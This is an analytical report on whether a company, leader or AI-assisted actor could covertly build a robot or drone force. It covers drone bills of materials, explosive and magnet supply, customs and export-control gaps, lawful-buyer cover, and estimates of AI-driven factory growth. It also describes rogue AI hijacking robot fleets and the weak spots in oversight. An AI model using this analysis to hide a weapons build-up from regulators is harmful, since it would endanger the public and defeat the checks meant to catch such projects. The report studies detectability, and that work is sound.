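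Four-legged robots are the most likely to carry weapons where vehicles cannot go. Chinese troops exercised with a rifle-carrying robot dog in Cambodia in 2024. In February 2026, a state-linked Chinese company showed a production-ready model with four anti-tank missiles at an arms fair in Riyadh, according to the RUSI commentary. Urbanski expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and haul supplies, and thinks those that fight will be four-legged robots, aircraft and boats, not humanoids.

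Foundation, a San Francisco start-up, openly promotes its Phantom humanoid for military use. Unitree pledged in 2022, along with Boston Dynamics, Agility and three other organisations, not to arm its general-purpose robots. Yet the RUSI commentary, citing an analysis in War on the Rocks, lists Unitree among the commercial firms that Chinese procurement and incentive schemes have turned into military suppliers. Supplying an army does not necessarily mean supplying armed robots, but the pledge is a weak guarantee of how buyers will use the robots.

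### Turning a civilian fleet into a force

A usurper might not need to order military robots. In the open version of Forethought's scenario, a company that dominates industry already has a fleet of robots doing real civilian work, so it doesn't need to build anything in secret.

A smaller version of such a fleet may exist soon. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy, according to Lambert. One company would then control a fleet 5 to 10 per cent the size of the one in the occupation case, for an ordinary commercial reason. There is no evidence that Tesla intends anything else, and robots with fragile hands would be of little use as police.

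In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) are most concerned about the misuse of robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Millions of such robots might be "one software update or hack away" from attacking people and infrastructure. Robots that lack one of these features can do less harm, and a hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do very little. By this test, today's humanoids fall short mainly on hands and AI.

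The RAND paper is about hackers, hostile states or rogue AI taking over other people's robots, and it explicitly leaves out armies that a state builds for war. Its worst cases are attacks on ports, fuel stores and other infrastructure. Hijacking requires less of the robots than occupation does, because a hijacker might need them for only a few hours, while an occupier needs them to work every day for years.

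Vermeer and colleagues suggest several precautions. Civilian robots could accept software updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station, and wireless commands only from authorised controllers. They could also carry receivers that can trigger a safe shutdown. Governments could ban armed civilian robots and require makers to leave out abilities that a robot doesn't need for its job.

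Most of these locks would stop a thief but not the manufacturer. The manufacturer writes the updates and would probably also run the charging stations, so it could send hostile software through the approved channel. A shutdown receiver would help only if someone outside the company could trigger it and the manufacturer had not disabled it. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that rogue builders could ignore the rules and that inspecting very large numbers of robots would be difficult.

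If a usurper had bought the robots, their maker might be able to shut them down or refuse to update them. Chinese companies made more than 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, by TechNode's count, so a buyer outside China would probably depend on a company there. Very capable AI might be able to replace the software, but it would have to do this on thousands of robots without being locked out or breaking them.

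Even if the owner had full control of the software, the machines would still be unarmed. Arming 200,000 of them would take a very large supply of weapons and ammunition, which a civilian company has no ordinary reason to buy. Civilian humanoids also have little protection against bullets, and the weight of added armour would reduce the load they could carry and drain their batteries sooner.

Batteries already limit how long the robots can work. Unitree lists about two hours of running time for the G1. If charging took as long as running, each robot would be available for 84 hours a week instead of the 120 assumed earlier, and cover the hours of 1.4 soldiers instead of two. UBTech's Walker S2 can change its own battery, which shortens the break but requires spare batteries and a safe place to charge them. Opponents could stop the robots without fighting them by cutting power to the charging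 stations.

Spare parts would be another weakness. A usurper whose robots used hands and gears from outside suppliers would need those suppliers to keep delivering after the coup, unless the company had stockpiled parts or could make its own. Lambert reports that Tesla's suppliers already struggle to maintain quality at higher volumes.

### Turning a civilian factory to weapons

In Forethought's scenario, the general-purpose robots only make the tiny drones, which do the fighting. This avoids many of the problems of arming humanoids, because the robots can stay indoors near their chargers and spare parts.

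Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X at its Fremont plant in early May 2026, and in August it was making several hundred Optimus robots a week on the converted line. This is some evidence for Davidson's view that an industrial base could switch products within a few months. But Tesla had spent years developing Optimus, and it moved workers and engineers from its car lines to the robot line. Five months after the line stopped making cars, Tesla's engineers were still changing parts of the robot's design.

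A switch to small drones should be easier, since people can assemble them at ordinary workbenches. Figures from Neros and PDW suggest that making 10,000 drones over six months would take 1,500 to 2,600 square metres, which would fit in one corner of a large robot factory. The RUSI commentary cites an estimate that China's civilian drone factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year if ordered to. That is more than 100 times Ukraine's FPV capacity at the start of 2026. The commentary does not explain the calculation, so it is safer to treat the number as a claim about potential than as a production forecast.

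To assemble FPV drones, the robots would still need the dexterity to fix wiring and solder small connections, which Tesla's robots lack. Until their hands improve, the company would need specialised machines or human workers, who could reveal the project. A humanoid factory also doesn't stock propellers or explosive charges, so converting the plant would begin with ordering them, unless the company had stockpiled them in advance.

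## Components, explosives and what customs records show

Most public knowledge of what attack drones contain comes from teardowns, in which investigators take apart recovered drones and record their components. Trade records can then show who sold similar components, who bought them and when. Teardowns give an idea of how much material an autonomous army would need, and trade records show which officials might notice the purchases.

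### What each machine contains

Conflict Armament Research, a British group that documents weapons in war zones, examined 20 Shahed-type drones in Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 and recorded nearly 2,000 components. It identified the makers of more than 1,400 of them, and all but 15 of those came from companies outside Russia and Iran (Hayes, 2025, *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*).

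The number of foreign parts in a drone depends on which factory built it. Ukrainian military intelligence found 294 in a Geran-2 from Yelabuga and 112 in one from the Kupol plant in Izhevsk, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Russian drones exploit European technologies to strike Ukraine, and beyond*. Yelabuga uses more Russian-made units, such as the one that distributes power, but those units contain many imported chips. Kupol buys more finished units from China. Making units locally therefore reduces import records less than one might expect, unless the country also makes the chips.

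The table gives an approximate bill of materials for one machine of each kind. The humanoid's motor and magnet figures are for Tesla's Optimus and come from *2025 NdFeB Market*, an analysis by the Chinese metals-price service SMM. The humanoid's battery capacity is the one Tesla announced in 2022. The defence publisher Janes gives the 250-kilogram take-off weight for a variant of the Shahed-136. The battery, magnet and airframe figures for the FPV drone are rough estimates.

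| Item | FPV drone | Geran-type drone | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | About 0.2 kWh | Small, for the electronics | About 2.3 kWh |
| Electric motors | 4 | A few small servo motors | More than 40 |
| Rare-earth magnets | About 30 g | Very little | 2 to 4 kg |
| Processors | A few small chips, plus one for autonomy | Several, for navigation and control | A main computer and many motor controllers |
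| Cameras | 1 | None in the basic model | Several |
| Engine | None | 1 piston engine, or a jet in newer models | None |
| Airframe | Carbon fibre, under 1 kg | Fibreglass and carbon fibre (250 kg at take-off, with fuel and warhead) | Metal and plastic (about 60 kg in all) |
| Explosive | About 1 kg | 50 to 90 kg | None |

The Geran column will go out of date fastest. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* argues that the drone's distinguishing feature is how quickly Russia changes its subsystems, so a list of components found in one year's wreckage may be wrong by the next year.

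### Materials for the three forces

Multiplying these figures by the size of each force gives the totals below, which exclude spares and production losses. A dash marks an amount too small or too uncertain to estimate.

| Material | Seizure case (10,000 FPV drones) | Bombardment case (60,000 long-range drones) | Occupation case (200,000 robots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 40,000 | – | More than 8 million |
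| Rare-earth magnets | 0.3 tonnes | – | 400 to 800 tonnes |
| Battery capacity | 2 MWh | – | 460 MWh |
| Piston or jet engines | 0 | 60,000 | 0 |
| Explosive | 10 tonnes | 3,000 to 5,400 tonnes | 0 |

None of the forces would strain the world's supply of magnets. China exported 57,390 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2025 at an average of $48,037 a tonne, according to Metalnomist's *China's rare earth magnet exports slip in 2025 as controls tighten* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) says that the 58,000 tonnes exported in 2024 were enough to make components for millions of cars. The seizure force would need about three minutes' worth of China's 2025 exports, and the occupation force would need between 0.7 and 1.4 per cent of the year's total, costing $19 million to $38 million.

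Batteries are even easier to obtain. The agency estimates that world demand for lithium-ion batteries passed a million megawatt-hours in 2024, and the occupation force would need less than 0.05 per cent of that. The 10,000 small drones would need about as much battery capacity as 30 electric cars.

The bombardment case needs few magnets but many electronic parts. At 112 to 294 foreign parts per drone, 60,000 drones would contain 6.7 million to 17.6 million foreign parts. Most are tiny, and even the larger ones make small cargoes. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found customs records of a Chinese company shipping satellite navigation antennas worth more than $1 million to Yelabuga. The antennas weighed just over 300 kilograms.

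The explosives needed would be a much larger share of the available supply. Nitro-Chem in Poland, NATO's largest producer of TNT, makes roughly 10,000 tonnes a year. In 2025 it agreed to supply the United States with 18,000 tonnes over three years, or 6,000 tonnes a year. The bombardment case would use 8 to 15 tonnes a day, which over a year is between half and nine-tenths of the annual US supply under that agreement. The whole seizure force would need about as much explosive as the bombardment force uses in one day.

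Commercial explosives are far more plentiful. American mines, quarries and builders use roughly two million tonnes a year, mostly cheap mixtures for breaking rock. The ten tonnes in the seizure case is one part in 200,000 of that, too little to stand out by quantity alone. Whether anyone noticed would depend on who was allowed to buy explosives and who had to record the sale.

### Inputs with few suppliers

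Magnets are plentiful, but China makes nearly all of them. In 2024 it made 94 per cent of the world's sintered permanent magnets, the strong type used in most high-performance motors, up from about half in 2005, according to the IEA. The RUSI commentary puts China's share of the permanent magnets in drone motors and robot joints at 90 to 98 per cent. China also refined 91 per cent and mined 60 per cent of the rare earths that go into magnets.

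A builder who avoided China would therefore be a much more important customer. If world output is about 200,000 tonnes a year, the low end of industry estimates, factories outside China make about 12,000 tonnes, and the occupation force would take 3 to 7 per cent of that. Those factories have other customers waiting, so their staff would probably remember an order of that size.

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for some magnets, and exports fell sharply for two months. The IEA reports that some carmakers outside China had to cut production or close plants temporarily. Production of Tesla's Optimus robot also stopped, according to RUSI. Elon Musk told investors in April that China wanted assurances that Tesla would not use the magnets for military purposes. So Chinese officials were asking about military uses of humanoid robots when Tesla had made very few of them.

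The supply of small drones also depends on China. According to OSW, about 98 per cent of the drones under 7 kilograms that Ukraine imported in 2024 came from China, nearly 600,000 in all. China also supplies much of what Ukrainian factories put into their own drones, including carbon fibre, motors, batteries, cameras and antennas. This dependence does not make a small buyer conspicuous, because 10,000 drones would be about six days' worth of Ukraine's imports from China.

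Engines for long-range drones come from fewer companies. Most Shaheds use a German-designed piston engine, the Limbach L550E, or a copy such as the Iranian MD550. The L550E was developed for light aircraft, so an order for 5,000 a month would be hard to explain as civilian demand.

Military explosives have the fewest suppliers. One Army-owned plant in Tennessee makes nearly all US-produced RDX, a common military explosive. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986 and is now building a new TNT plant in Kentucky. A private buyer of thousands of tonnes would be dealing with companies that sell mainly to governments and already have more orders than they can easily fill.

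### What customs officers record

Customs agencies classify every shipment with a tariff code, a number that identifies the type of goods. The customs declaration also gives the sender, receiver, weight, value and country of origin. The codes range from specific to very broad.

Even complete drones were hard to find in trade statistics until recently. Ukraine has counted them separately only since 2023, according to OSW. Ukraine's records list the country where a drone was made, but most drones arrive through other countries. Poland exported €482 million of drones to Ukraine in 2024, so someone looking only at direct sales from China would miss much of the trade.

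Once investigators know what a weapon contains, they can draw up a useful list of tariff codes. The G7 countries and the European Union have a Common High Priority List of 50 codes for goods that Russia wants for its weapons. According to Hayes, Conflict Armament Research compared the list with components from Shahed-type drones and two types of missile, and found that less than 10 per cent of the components fell outside it. But the same codes cover an enormous amount of ordinary trade. This volume makes the controls hard to enforce, according to *The Cat's Out of the Bag*, a study by the Wisconsin Project, an American non-proliferation group.

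Customs officers see few of the goods that are shipped. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime says that authorities screen less than 2 per cent of the world's shipping containers. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2016 that American customs officers scan about 5 per cent of seaborne containers with X-rays or similar equipment. Officers choose many of these containers because their paperwork looks suspicious, so the chance of inspection varies widely.

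More inspections of drone parts would probably make little difference. An officer who opened a box declared as motors would find motors, which are legal to own. It would be more useful to know who ordered them and why, and an export licence is more likely to record that than a customs declaration.

### Chinese and American export controls in late 2026

An exporter who applies for a licence normally has to name the final user and explain what the goods are for, so officials can ask questions before the goods leave. Because China makes so many of the parts, its licensing officials are among the best placed in the world to see who will use them and for what.

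China's April 2025 licensing rules for seven rare earths remain in force. They cover dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers add to high-performance magnets (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). In October 2025 China announced wider controls that would have covered five more rare earths and foreign products containing Chinese ones. A month later it suspended the new controls for a year, and it has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

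New rules on drone parts took effect on 18 November 2026. The Commerce Ministry issued them jointly with the customs administration and a department of the Central Military Commission, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, lists some of the items that need a licence:

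- autopilots designed for drones
- drones that can fly for three hours or more, beyond the operator's sight
- drone engines above 16 kilowatts, and jet engines with at least 400 newtons of thrust
- some radio equipment, including systems that let one ground station control more than ten aircraft

Certain electric motors and speed controllers also need a licence, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026).

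These rules affect the bombardment case more than the seizure case. The Limbach engine produces about 37 kilowatts, more than twice the limit, and The Moscow Times reports that the rules cover some engines used at Yelabuga. Officials designed the limits mainly for larger aircraft, and they have made it easier to export some drones now common in farming and inspection. Exporters of certain drones with shorter endurance can use a simpler procedure, though they must still file information before each shipment. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, welcomed the rules but said they left out some critical components of Russian drones.

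Licensing works only if customs officers know which goods require a licence, so China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) publishes an annual catalogue of them. The latest, *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025), is based on both the export control list and the tariff schedule.

American buyers face closer scrutiny. Since August, China has reviewed every export of controlled drone items to the United States case by case, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). In June it put ten American organisations, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal, on its control list (Thomson Reuters, *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reported in November that China also still bans exports of dual-use goods,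 which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. These measures are aimed at military buyers and depend on those buyers being identified.

The United States has been relaxing its controls on drone exports. In January the Commerce Department's export control bureau allowed companies to send some drones to close partners without an individual licence, though they must still notify and report (BIS, 2026). The law firm Steptoe describes a further relaxation in August, partly for items that buyers can now get anywhere in the world. American officials will therefore review fewer sales in advance.

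### How investigators have traced drone parts

The Telegraph searched trade data compiled by the company Sayari for Chinese sales to companies making Shahed-type drones at Yelabuga. It found that 97 suppliers had sold them over $60 million worth of goods in two years, according to Babel's *China sold over $60 million worth of drone parts to Russia*. The goods included aircraft engines, microchips, camera lenses and carbon fibre.

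The sales in The Telegraph's data came to $60 million over two years, or $2.5 million a month. In 2024 Yelabuga made about 640 drones a month at about $80,000 each, for a monthly total of about $51 million. The recorded sales were therefore only about 5 per cent of production costs. Wages, Russian parts and Iranian kits account for some of the difference, but the data probably also missed a good deal of trade through intermediaries.

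In leaked Russian customs records from January 2024 to March 2025, a group of newsrooms found 672 shipments of sanctioned components made by European firms, according to Kyiv Post's *EU-Made Parts Found in Killer Russian Drones Despite Sanctions*. The shipments came from 178 companies, mostly in China and Hong Kong, an average of fewer than four each. There is no evidence that the European manufacturers broke sanctions.

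Customs records can miss a part that is shipped inside another product. The Austrian company ams-OSRAM delivered a small motion sensor to a Hong Kong company in July 2024, and it went on to a company in mainland China. The following year, Ukrainian investigators found it in a Geran-2 drone. The leaked customs records showed no ams-OSRAM products entering Russia after early 2024. The Kyiv Independent concluded that the sensor had probably arrived inside a Chinese servo drive, which customs would have recorded as a different product.

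Litnarovych's *Why Russia's Shahed Drone Program Cannot Survive Without China* explains that Frontelligence Insight, a Ukrainian research group, combined customs data with inside information and public sources. The group's *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing* describes a shipment of carburettors to Russia in August 2024 that weighed 1,050 kilograms and cost $85,452. The group estimated that the shipment could equip up to 1,000 drone engines. At that rate, a year's supply of carburettors for all 60,000 drones in the bombardment case would weigh only about 63 tonnes and cost about $5 million.

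Shipments of machine tools can also reveal a military build-up. In *EU Citizen's Company Sent Sanctioned Equipment to Russian Defense Firms*, Yurchenko and Bodrero (2026) used trade data to trace more than $5 million of European metalworking machinery that a Turkish company sent to two Russian metal plants.

The findings came out long after the goods had arrived.

| Investigation | Date of shipments | Date of publication | Delay |
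|---|---|---|---|
| Frontelligence Insight | August 2024 | August 2025 | About 12 months |
| Kyiv Post's report on European parts | January 2024 to March 2025 | Early 2026 | About 11 to 25 months |
| Yurchenko and Bodrero | 2023 and 2024 | June 2026 | About 18 to 41 months |

Parts can reach the battlefield much faster than that. Hayes describes a power converter made in China in the second week of January 2023. About 14 weeks later, on 22 April, investigators found it in a Shahed that had crashed in Ukraine. A builder who needed six months to make 10,000 drones could finish before any of these investigations were published.

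Journalists are slow partly because they have to wait for someone to leak or sell the data. Customs agencies receive the declarations as the goods move, and intelligence services can obtain some of them soon afterwards. The delay before journalists publish is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a government could act if it were looking.

A more serious problem is that these investigators knew what they were looking for. They had wreckage, a list of parts and the name of a factory. Conflict Armament Research sent manufacturers more than 1,500 trace requests, and many led to the same few large distributors, which suggests that distributors are a good place to watch. But nobody could send a trace request about a secret drone force that had not yet attacked anyone. *Airborne Axis*, a study of the drone deal between Iran and Russia by the American research group C4ADS, also relied on leaked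 records. Hackers released 10 gigabytes of files from an Iranian company involved in the deal, according to The Spokesman-Review. The files came out in early 2024, after the plant had started regular production.

The history of the Shahed's engine is a better test of early detection. Iran probably bought as many as 34 Limbach engines in 2005 and 2006 through front companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan, according to the Wisconsin Project. Leaked diplomatic cables show that American officials suspected the engines were for drones, and Germany reportedly opened an investigation. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the number of engines in the bombardment case, but Western governments were already watching Iran closely.

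The programme continued after the purchases were noticed. An Iranian company was advertising copies of the engine by 2011. From 2023, Russia's Kupol plant used intermediaries to buy engines from Xiamen Limbach, the German firm's Chinese sister company. The United States imposed sanctions on Xiamen Limbach in October 2024, about 19 years after Iran's first purchases.

### Why explosives are harder to hide

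Governments track explosives much more closely than motors or chips. In the United States, almost anyone who receives explosives needs a federal licence or permit, however small the amount. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives must inspect each licence holder at least once every three years, and anyone who discovers explosives missing must report it within 24 hours. The country has fewer than 10,000 licence holders, a far smaller group to watch than the companies that buy electric motors.

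In the European Union, packaged explosives for civilian use carry a unique code, and companies must keep records that show who had each item and when. Electronic components have no comparable tracking system. One European manufacturer told Conflict Armament Research that it mass-produces its components without serial numbers and cannot see who buys them from its distributors.

Because of these differences, explosives would attract attention in much smaller quantities than drone parts. Customs would probably not notice consumer-grade parts for 10,000 small drones. By weight they would fill one or two shipping containers, and thousands of legitimate companies buy the same things. Parts for 60,000 long-range drones would be more conspicuous, mainly because of the engines. An unlicensed private organisation would struggle to buy even a fraction of the ten tonnes of explosive in the seizure case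 without being questioned, and it could hardly obtain thousands of tonnes without help from a government or major military supplier.

The builder could try to make the explosives instead, but that would require a chemical plant, with its own permits, raw materials and accident risks. Even if very capable AI supplied the expertise, the plant would still need chemicals from other companies, and many governments require sellers to report suspicious purchases.

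Licensing is a much weaker safeguard against a head of state. Armed forces keep their own stocks, largely outside the civilian system, and the officials who issue licences work for the government. A leader building a personal drone force could order warheads as ordinary military supplies. The officers who keep the inventories and the auditors who check them would be the most likely to notice.

### Buyers with a lawful reason

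Customs and licensing systems work best against buyers who have no good explanation for their purchases. The builder in the Forethought scenario is a large robotics company, which would have a good one. RUSI points out that military drones and robots may share actuators, batteries and sensors. A company making 200,000 humanoids would buy more than 8 million motors, and the 40,000 motors for the seizure force would add only 0.5 per cent. The batteries would add about 0.4 per cent. Drone motors differ from those in a robot's joints, so a supplier might wonder about the order, but a company that also sold delivery or inspection drones could explain it easily.

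Export controls offer little protection here, because they often depend on what the seller knows. Catch-all rules can require a licence for unlisted goods meant for a weapon, but the exporter needs information about the intended use. Sellers also have little reason to suspect a good customer. UNITED24 Media, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a Chinese company that advertised Limbach engines beside a picture resembling a Shahed. A representative said its products were for civilian drones and that AI might have generated some of the advertising.

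Buying a manufacturer can attract even less attention than buying its products. A businessman based in Germany bought the engine maker Limbach from its founding family in 2011, and a Chinese company took it over completely in 2017. The Wisconsin Project thinks the first sale may not have raised concern because the engines were not advanced technology, but argues that the second should have because Iran's interest in them was known by then. It recommends that governments review foreign purchases of companies that make parts on the priority lists. Such reviews would not cover a domestic AI company's purchase of a domestic motor maker.

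Yelabuga is an example of how a civilian business can make a weapons factory harder to identify. In January 2023 Albatross, a reconnaissance-drone maker which later shared a building with the Geran factory, announced plans to work there, mainly for civilian customers. A month later, after the Wall Street Journal reported that Iran and Russia planned a drone factory in the town, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2023) searched for it. They identified Albatross as a company of interest but found no connection to Iran. None of the companies listed in the industrial zone seemed to have a mainly military purpose, and satellite images showed no significant security.

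The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) found that if recruiters for the zone mentioned drone work at all, they talked about the Albatross drones, although another company was making Shaheds in far greater numbers. The 2023 search therefore came very close to the right place, but it started from a newspaper report about a secret agreement. In public business records, the analysts found a plausible civilian drone maker but no proof of anything else.

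The lawful-buyer argument is weaker for explosives, because a company that makes warehouse robots has no obvious use for them. But a defence contractor that already fits warheads to its drones could order ten tonnes as part of its normal business.

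## How fast AI-run factories could multiply

A builder who could not buy 200,000 robots without drawing attention might buy a few thousand and have them make the rest. If robots can staff the factories that make robots, a small factory base can use its own output to expand. The time it needs to produce an army would then depend mainly on how quickly it could double in size.

### The industrial explosion

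In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect physical production to speed up in three stages once AI can do most intellectual work. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robots and more factories. Finally, microscopic machines take over production, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

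The first stage needs no new robots, because workers could wear cameras and microphones and follow an AI's instructions. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual work would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by twelve, which they round to ten.

The influx of office workers raises output by adding people, so it would not help a conspirator. Without it, output per worker rises about sixfold. A plant with 20,000 workers, the number Yelabuga's dormitories could hold in early 2026, would still need more than 3,000 to match its current output. The gain would be smaller at a factory that was already well run.

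Davidson and Hadshar estimate that once robots do the work, their number could at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots. The estimate assumes that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, but that robot hardware is no better than today's.

### Two ways to estimate the doubling time

The simpler estimate compares the value of factories and machines with the value of what they produce:

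- doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year

Forethought cites US Bureau of Economic Analysis figures for 2022, when American manufacturers used $5.4 billion of physical capital to produce $2.6 billion of value. Both figures must be in trillions, because $5.4 billion would be only about one part in 9,000 of the country's roughly $50 trillion in fixed assets. The error does not affect the ratio of capital to annual value, which is 2.1 years. A summary table in the note also inverts the division, but the calculation in the text is correct.

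Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. It may be too short, because complex factories often take more than a year to build and human labour makes up roughly half the cost of producing capital. But automated factories can run day and night, and AI management might make them two to four times as productive. Davidson and Hadshar settle on about a year or less.

The formula leaves out compounding and wear. If every new machine starts work as soon as it is built, the doubling time falls from 2.1 years to 1.4. If a tenth of the machines also wear out each year, it rises back to 1.8 years. A bigger problem is that American manufacturers make food and medicine as well as machinery, and food and medicine cannot be used to build new factories. Manufacturers also rely on mines, power stations and roads that the $5.4 trillion does not include.

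The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive per hour would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, the builder would have to pay for new factories in one year instead of ten, making that part of the cost ten times as large. New factories also take one to two years to build. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Replacing human engineers and managers with cheap AI might then halve it, to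 about a year or less.

The estimate is less certain than this figure suggests. The main text puts the initial doubling time at around a year, but the appendix concludes that it is a few years. The second method also depends on the price of a robot that can do everything a skilled worker can, which nobody sells yet.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. They think doubling times might eventually fall to weeks or days, because rats and fruit flies can multiply that fast. The comparison with animals may be a fair guide to what is physically possible, but it doesn't help much in estimating what a factory could do in its first few years.

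### What the US economy's own records imply

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder starts from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. One entry might show how much electricity goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium, and another how much aluminium goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment.

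The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The idea is easiest to see with a single industry:

- g = (1 − a − d) / b

Here g is the yearly growth rate. For each dollar of yearly output, a is the materials used up, d is the equipment worn out, and b is the equipment needed. Suppose a is 30 cents, d is 10 cents and b is $1.20. That leaves 60 cents of every dollar to invest, enough to equip another 50 cents of yearly output, so the economy grows at 50 per cent a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in about 1.4 years. With hundreds of industries, g is the highest rate at which all of them can expand together while supplying what the others need.

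Binder applies this method to the 2017 US tables, which cover 402 industries, and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), the technical version, uses 398 sectors and shows how the result depends on the assumptions. The table converts the paper's growth rates into doubling times in years.

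| Assumptions | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots at $30,000 each, plus computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Robots and computing at ten times that cost | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| $30,000 robots, costlier mining and energy, construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The price of robots has little effect on the maximum growth rate, because robots would make up only 1.4 per cent of output in the fastest-growing economy. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent of output, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent. The United States has far too little of both today to start growing at the maximum rate immediately.

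Binder therefore expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years. Electricity output, which he considers the best single guide to the size of the economy, would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would grow much faster, from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that the maximum growth rate could be about twice as high, with doubling times of four to eight months. Factories without people would not need offices or payroll departments, and could use cheaper, less durable machines or older production methods that need less equipment. He is confident about the savings on offices but much less confident about the rest.

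Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables can show how fast a fully automated economy could grow, but not whether anyone will be able to automate one.

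### Converting car factories

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects the first large wave of robots to come from existing factories. He told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that a company with superintelligent AI would probably buy car factories or work with their owners, since cars and robots use similar parts and materials. At first the company would also hire millions of people to work in special economic zones, with AI coaching them through their phones.

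Kokotajlo based his estimate of how fast AI-run factories could multiply on American mobilisation in the Second World War, and guessed that superintelligence could mobilise industry about five times faster. He reasoned that if Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, then people have not reached the limit, and superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. This is a guess about management ability and is not based on data from factories.

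*How quickly could robots scale up?*, a short online analysis, estimates that converted car factories could be making a billion robots a year in under five years. Kokotajlo commented that people alone might increase production from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in about five years if they mobilised as they did in the Second World War, and that superintelligence might need only one year. The aircraft totals in The Saturday Evening Post's *America Overcomes Its Biggest Weakness* (2015) show how fast wartime production grew.

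| Year | US aircraft built | Increase on previous year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,086 | – | – |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 times | 7 months |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 times | 14 months |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 times | 6 years |

Aircraft output rose about sixteenfold in four years, while going from 10,000 robots to a billion would be a 100,000-fold increase. Some of the slowdown in 1944 was deliberate, because the country was making more aircraft than it could use, but growth had already been slowing for two years. At five times the wartime speed, a sixteenfold increase would take about ten months. It would raise world production of humanoids from its level in the third quarter of 2026 to about a million a year, which is more than enough for the occupation case but a thousandth of the billion Kokotajlo had in mind.

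General Motors' wartime conversion of five plants on the American east coast is a good test of how fast one company can switch products. The plants had made cars, batteries and other parts. According to General Aviation News (2020), the company could not switch from cars to aircraft overnight because the materials and engineering were so different. It set up a new division, Eastern Aircraft, on 21 January 1942.

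History of War's *Eastern Aircraft Division FM-1 Wildcat* reports that the General Motors division received a contract for 1,800 Wildcat fighters in April and flew the first on 31 August, just over seven months after the division was created. It built more than 800 of that model in 1943, or about 70 a month. General Motors had idle factories, an experienced workforce, the US Navy as a customer and a finished design from the aircraft maker Grumman, but getting from the decision to the first few aircraft still took most of a year.

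Modern conversions take about as long as Eastern Aircraft's did. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months. A new factory takes six to nine months in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. If superintelligence did Eastern Aircraft's work five times faster, the first machine would appear in about six weeks.

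A conversion on this scale is also hard to keep secret. *From Building Buicks to Bombers During WWII* reports that thousands of General Motors employees learned from a newspaper that they now worked for an aircraft company. Kokotajlo's zones with millions of workers would be even more public, so his argument is mainly about how fast a government or company could build an army in the open.

### What could slow growth down

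Construction time limits growth even when money and labour are plentiful. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a two-year delay before new buildings become productive raises the doubling time of an economy running day and night from about 0.9 to 1.4 years. Binder's fastest estimates assume that AI eliminates all regulatory delays. A company that still had to wait for planning permission and power connections would grow more slowly, and officials would learn something about the project from each application.

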